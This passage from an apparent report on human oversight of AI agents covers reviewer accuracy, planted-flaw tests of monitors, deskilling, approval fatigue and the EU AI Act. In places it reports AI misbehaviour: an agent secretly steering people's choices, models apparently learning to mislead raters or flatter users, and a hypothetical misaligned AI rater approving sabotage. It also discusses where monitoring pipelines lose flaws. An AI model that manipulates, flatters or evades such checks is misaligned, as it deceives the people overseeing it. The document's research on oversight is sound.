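Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The biggest loss came between the second and third stages, because many participants only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

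Reviewers therefore need an idea of what might be wrong, which a request for "a careful check" doesn't give them. A team could list the requirements that existing tests don't cover and have reviewers focus on those. Dissanayake and colleagues suggested this kind of support but didn't test it.

The reviewers' confidence did little to show which tasks needed a second look. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the silent defect unfixed. The time they spent was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

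Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. For this job, a company should probably look for people who know the subject, even if they have little experience with agents.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people who oversee a reliable agent would be at their least careful most of the time.

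The experiment doesn't show whether people add anything to an AI reviewer, because no separate AI checked the same code. The tasks were also short, and the defects were much harder to find in some than in others. People fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. In a large project, a person would have much more code to read for each defect. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that someone who approved an agent's work has checked the part that matters.

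### Approving decisions before they take effect

Companies can also require a person's approval for certain decisions, whether or not a monitor has flagged anything. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies publish a list of decisions that only people may authorise. Their examples include starting large training runs, releasing a model and weakening the oversight of agents in any way. People can spend hours on each of these decisions because they are rare and reviewed separately from the thousands of flags that monitors raise.

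Approval can still become a formality if an agent prepares the options. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly assigned to favour. Some of them might have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the agent influenced them. But it is a good reason for a company to have people write down their own view before they read the agent's recommendation, which is practical for a few large decisions.

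People are less useful where harm can happen within minutes. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. If pausing an agent causes little disruption, the monitor could pause it automatically so that it can't do more damage while a person decides whether it may continue.

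A sudden rise in flags could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags from one incident would take almost two years to read. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency but doubt this would be enough in a severe one. A company could decide in advance which agents to pause if the queue grows too long, so that safety doesn't depend on reviewers clearing the backlog.

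### Tests with planted flaws

A company can find out what its human reviewers catch by planting flaws in the work they review and counting how many they report. Other fields already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often the screeners spot them. American clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, and can face sanctions if they don't.

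AI companies have tested their monitors in a similar way. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts to measure what some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors miss. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review agents' work after the monitors do. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic describes evaluations of its automated monitoring but acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. The 80% rate in the example above is therefore a guess, and outsiders have no measured figure to replace it.

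Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. At the rates in the example, the monitors would flag 180 of 200 planted flaws, the filter would pass on 160 of those, and people would confirm 128. The whole pipeline would miss 72, or 36%. A company should record the losses at each stage as well as the total, because a better monitor wouldn't help much if most of the losses came from the filter or the reviewers.

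This test doesn't measure whether people can catch what the monitor misses, because the 20 unflagged transcripts never reach them. To measure that, the company has to put those 20 into the reviewers' queue, mixed with harmless ones. If reviewers recognise 12 of the 20, it would be worth having people read more high-stakes transcripts that the monitor passed. If they recognise only one, the company would probably gain more by improving the monitor. Twenty cases are enough to tell these two results apart, but estimating a precise rate would take more.

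Planted flaws probably make reviewers look better than they are. People who suspect a test may read more carefully, and planted flaws tend to resemble problems the company already knows about. But frequent tests with immediate feedback might keep reviewers alert, as an obvious failure seemed to do in the coding experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this with people who review agents' transcripts.

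Companies also have to repeat these tests, because both agents and monitors change. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked the properties that make agents possible to monitor, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of them are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. If reviewers read 50 transcripts a week and five of those are planted, they would need 32 weeks to get through the 160 planted transcripts in the example, and by then the company may have replaced both the agent and the monitor. To get a timely answer, a company will have to give its reviewers extra hours for the test.

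## Whether the human contribution lasts as models improve

A better AI reviewer leaves fewer mistakes for people to correct. People can't raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate, so when the AI is wrong on 2% of cases, even a person who corrected every mistake would add only 2 percentage points.

### The four outcomes with a better AI

In the earlier example, the human was right in 63 cases out of 100 and the AI in 65. Suppose the developer replaces the AI with better ones while the human and the cases stay the same, and the human still gets 37% of the AI's mistakes right. The human's total doesn't change, so

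override risk = AI accuracy − human accuracy + opportunity

| AI accuracy | Opportunity | Override risk | Override cases per opportunity case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13 | 15 | about 1 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 30.7 | about 8 |
| 98% | 0.7 | 35.7 | about 48 |

The human is equally good in every row. But when paired with the best AI, the human is wrong in about 48 disagreements for every one they get right, so a router would have to be extremely selective to gain anything from the human.

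In practice the 37% would change too. People will correct a smaller share of the AI's remaining mistakes if those are on cases that everyone finds hard, but they may correct a larger share if the AI keeps weaknesses that people don't have. Different models' errors also seem to be growing more alike, so a person could become a better partner than a second AI even while adding less overall.

The few remaining mistakes may be the most expensive ones. Suppose an AI monitor approves 1,000 actions by agents that can delete customers' data, and 20 of them are harmful. A person reviewing these actions with the error rates in the last row would stop about 7 harmful actions and about 360 harmless ones. If a harmful action costs $100,000 and a needless stop costs $100, the person prevents about $700,000 of damage and causes about $36,000 of delays. The company is much better off even though accuracy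 falls from 98% to 63%.

### Skills that fade with AI use

The number of AI mistakes people catch also depends on their own skill, which may fade if an AI does most of the looking. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out growths on the screen. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients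 afterwards.

In examinations with the software, the rate was 25.3%, about 3 points lower than the doctors' original rate, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. Someone who compared only examinations with and without AI after the change would conclude that the software added about 3 points. An oversight team could make the same mistake if it first measures its reviewers' unaided accuracy after they have started working with AI.

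The study can't show that AI caused the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, though these were too rare for the study to detect a moderate decline. Three of the researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters about it.

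A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of patients before AI was introduced, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was withdrawn. Among the experienced doctors, the rate fell from 28.3% before AI to 27.2% after it was withdrawn. This drop could be chance, but the margin of error includes a real fall of about five points.

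The two studies may not conflict. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still switching between examinations with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Many reviewers of AI outputs, like the Polish doctors, see AI advice on some cases and not on others. They could get used to waiting for a prompt even if they would recover after a few months without one.

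In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. Both practices would suit oversight teams. Skill can also grow with practice. In the fact-checking study, single raters working without AI improved from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and third rounds.

### Training against human approval

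The share of errors people catch can also fall while their skill stays the same, if training removes the errors they notice and leaves the others. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and people notice 60 of them. Training on their ratings removes 50 of those 60 and none of the other 40. The model now makes half as many errors, but people notice only 10 of the remaining 50, or 20%, down from 60%.

Worse, training might teach a model to convince raters even when it is wrong, because a wrong answer that convinces the rater earns the same reward as a right one. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on people's ratings. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. After training, the models were better at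 convincing people but no better at the tasks, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming.

That result now looks doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of it. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, not for winning human approval. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, they say their evidence is not comprehensive, so the question is still open.

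There is better evidence that approval rewards answers people like for the wrong reasons. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that ratings can cause this when they give too much weight to sounding supportive or confident. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims.

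Flattery is fairly easy to notice once someone looks for it, as the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update shows. These findings are therefore good evidence that quick ratings can reward the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that careful reviewers will stop being able to find errors. A developer can reduce the risk by having its test reviewers work differently from its training raters. If the training raters only read code, for instance, the test reviewers could run it on unusual inputs, since new reviewers who only read it would probably miss the same errors.

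### When approval becomes a formality

Skilled reviewers will still miss errors if agents produce work faster than anyone can check it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is already happening to people who must supervise the agents they use. After many harmless permission requests from an agent, its user stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

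Their argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, and Fitts and colleagues had already warned of it. Mitchell and colleagues likewise write that "oversight degrades the overseer."

Checking every decision quickly can catch fewer bad ones than checking some of them carefully, as a hypothetical example shows. A reviewer with six hours a day can spend nine minutes on each of 40 decisions, but only 54 seconds on each of 400. Suppose a nine-minute check catches 70% of bad decisions, a 54-second glance catches 5%, and 8 of the 400 decisions are bad. Glancing at all 400 would catch 0.4 bad decisions a day on average. Checking a random 40 properly would catch 0.56, and checking the 40 riskiest could catch far more. The company would then have to admit that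 nobody checked the other 360, but glancing at all 400 would still miss 95% of the bad decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers would find problems even harder to notice. The risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in a deployed agent.

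Their remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review or disagree with the agent less often. Either change could mean only that the agent has improved, so the company would need to plant errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data.

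Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it works. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. That seems right for users who supervise an agent while doing their own work. Employees whose only job is to check agents, and who have enough time to do it, may keep up better.

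### Why some researchers expect people to stay useful

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary because of their capabilities, their values and the limits of trust in AI. Rishub Jain has since co-founded Sampura Research, a nonprofit building judges that combine people and AI. Its founders expect that for many years people will have strengths that AI lacks, though they accept that AI alone might turn out to be the best judge.

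The argument from capability is that people and AI raters have different weaknesses, so a model in training would find it harder to exploit both than one. Suppose a model discovers a trick that always gets a wrong answer past the AI rater, while honest attempts are approved 70% of the time. If a person also checked every answer and caught the trick 40% of the time, without rejecting honest answers, the trick would succeed only 60% of the time and training would favour honest attempts. But if people checked only one answer in 20, the trick would still succeed 98% of the time.

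People who see only a small sample therefore can't do much through their ratings alone, but they can help a great deal if the developer uses the tricks they find to repair the AI rater. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this benefit because those tricks might rarely appear in the test cases. However, Jain and colleagues say only that people "might" be harder to exploit, and Xu and colleagues treat it as an open question when human input makes oversight more reliable under this kind of pressure.

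The argument from values is that people's preferences change, and that an AI can't know what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. This gives people authority over the goals, but it doesn't make them good at spotting errors. Someone can have the right to decide that an agent must never share medical records and still miss the place on page 300 of a transcript where it did. Authority over a preference also belongs to the person who holds it, and other people may be worse than an AI at predicting that preference. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet predicted the original user's choice better than other people did when the two replies clearly differed.

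A capable AI might predict what a group of people would decide after careful discussion, but someone would still have to compare its predictions with what real people decide, and repeat the comparison as their views change. That takes far fewer people than checking every output. Jain and colleagues expect that, even if AI does all the rating, people may still write the rules for AI systems and supply the judgements that developers use to train and test AI raters. The argument from values is much stronger for these jobs than for routine review.

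The argument from trust is that AI raters might be misaligned and sabotage the rating. People can do this too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. This can justify keeping a person even if they lower measured accuracy. Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that its AI rater will deliberately approve sabotage that costs $1 billion. A person with a 30% chance of catching it would save the company about $3 million in expectation. Accuracy tests are unlikely to show this value, because a rater capable of such a plan would probably rate honestly during tests.

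For this to work, the person needs evidence that the suspected rater doesn't control. Someone who reads only the rater's summaries can't catch what the rater leaves out, so the person needs the agent's original records. They also have to be able to recognise sabotage, and the company can test this by planting examples. If the person catches none of the examples, the company's distrust of the AI doesn't justify relying on that person.

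### The case for spending the money on better AI

People are slow and expensive, and AI's lead in accuracy is growing on many tasks. In the fact-checking study, an AI rater that made 29% fewer errors would have matched the best combination of people and AI without anyone's help. The improvement would also apply to every later sentence, while the company would have to pay people for each sentence they checked. People might improve on the new rater's results too, but this would have to be tested again with each new model.

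Jain and colleagues concede much of this. They call it "the default trajectory" that AI alone will consistently do better than people and AI together, and accept that there would then be little reason to keep people in most decisions. They also expect the comparison to become harder, because researchers need experts to supply the correct answers, and at some point nobody may be able to tell whether the experts or the AI raters are more reliable. It would then be difficult to show whether people still help.

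A developer could instead spend the money on better AI raters or on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written requirement. A proof that a payment program never sends the same payment twice covers every possible input, which no human reviewer could check. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for properties that can be checked without judgement, so that people can concentrate on the rest. But a proof can't show that the requirement was the right one, and nobody knows how to state precisely the requirement that an agent's plan not be deceptive. The case for replacing people is therefore strongest for routine checks with clear right answers.

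### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The law may require a company to keep people involved whether or not those people improve accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, intervene, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias.

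Jain and colleagues describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, but the Article doesn't require a person and an AI to perform better together than the AI alone, or set a minimum for how many of the AI's errors people must catch. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained in using AI suggests that awareness of automation bias may not prevent it. A company could probably comply with the Article's wording even if its reviewers rarely corrected anything.

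These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. An AI company's internal coding agents and their monitors will probably fall outside both groups, so the company will have to decide for itself how far people should oversee them.
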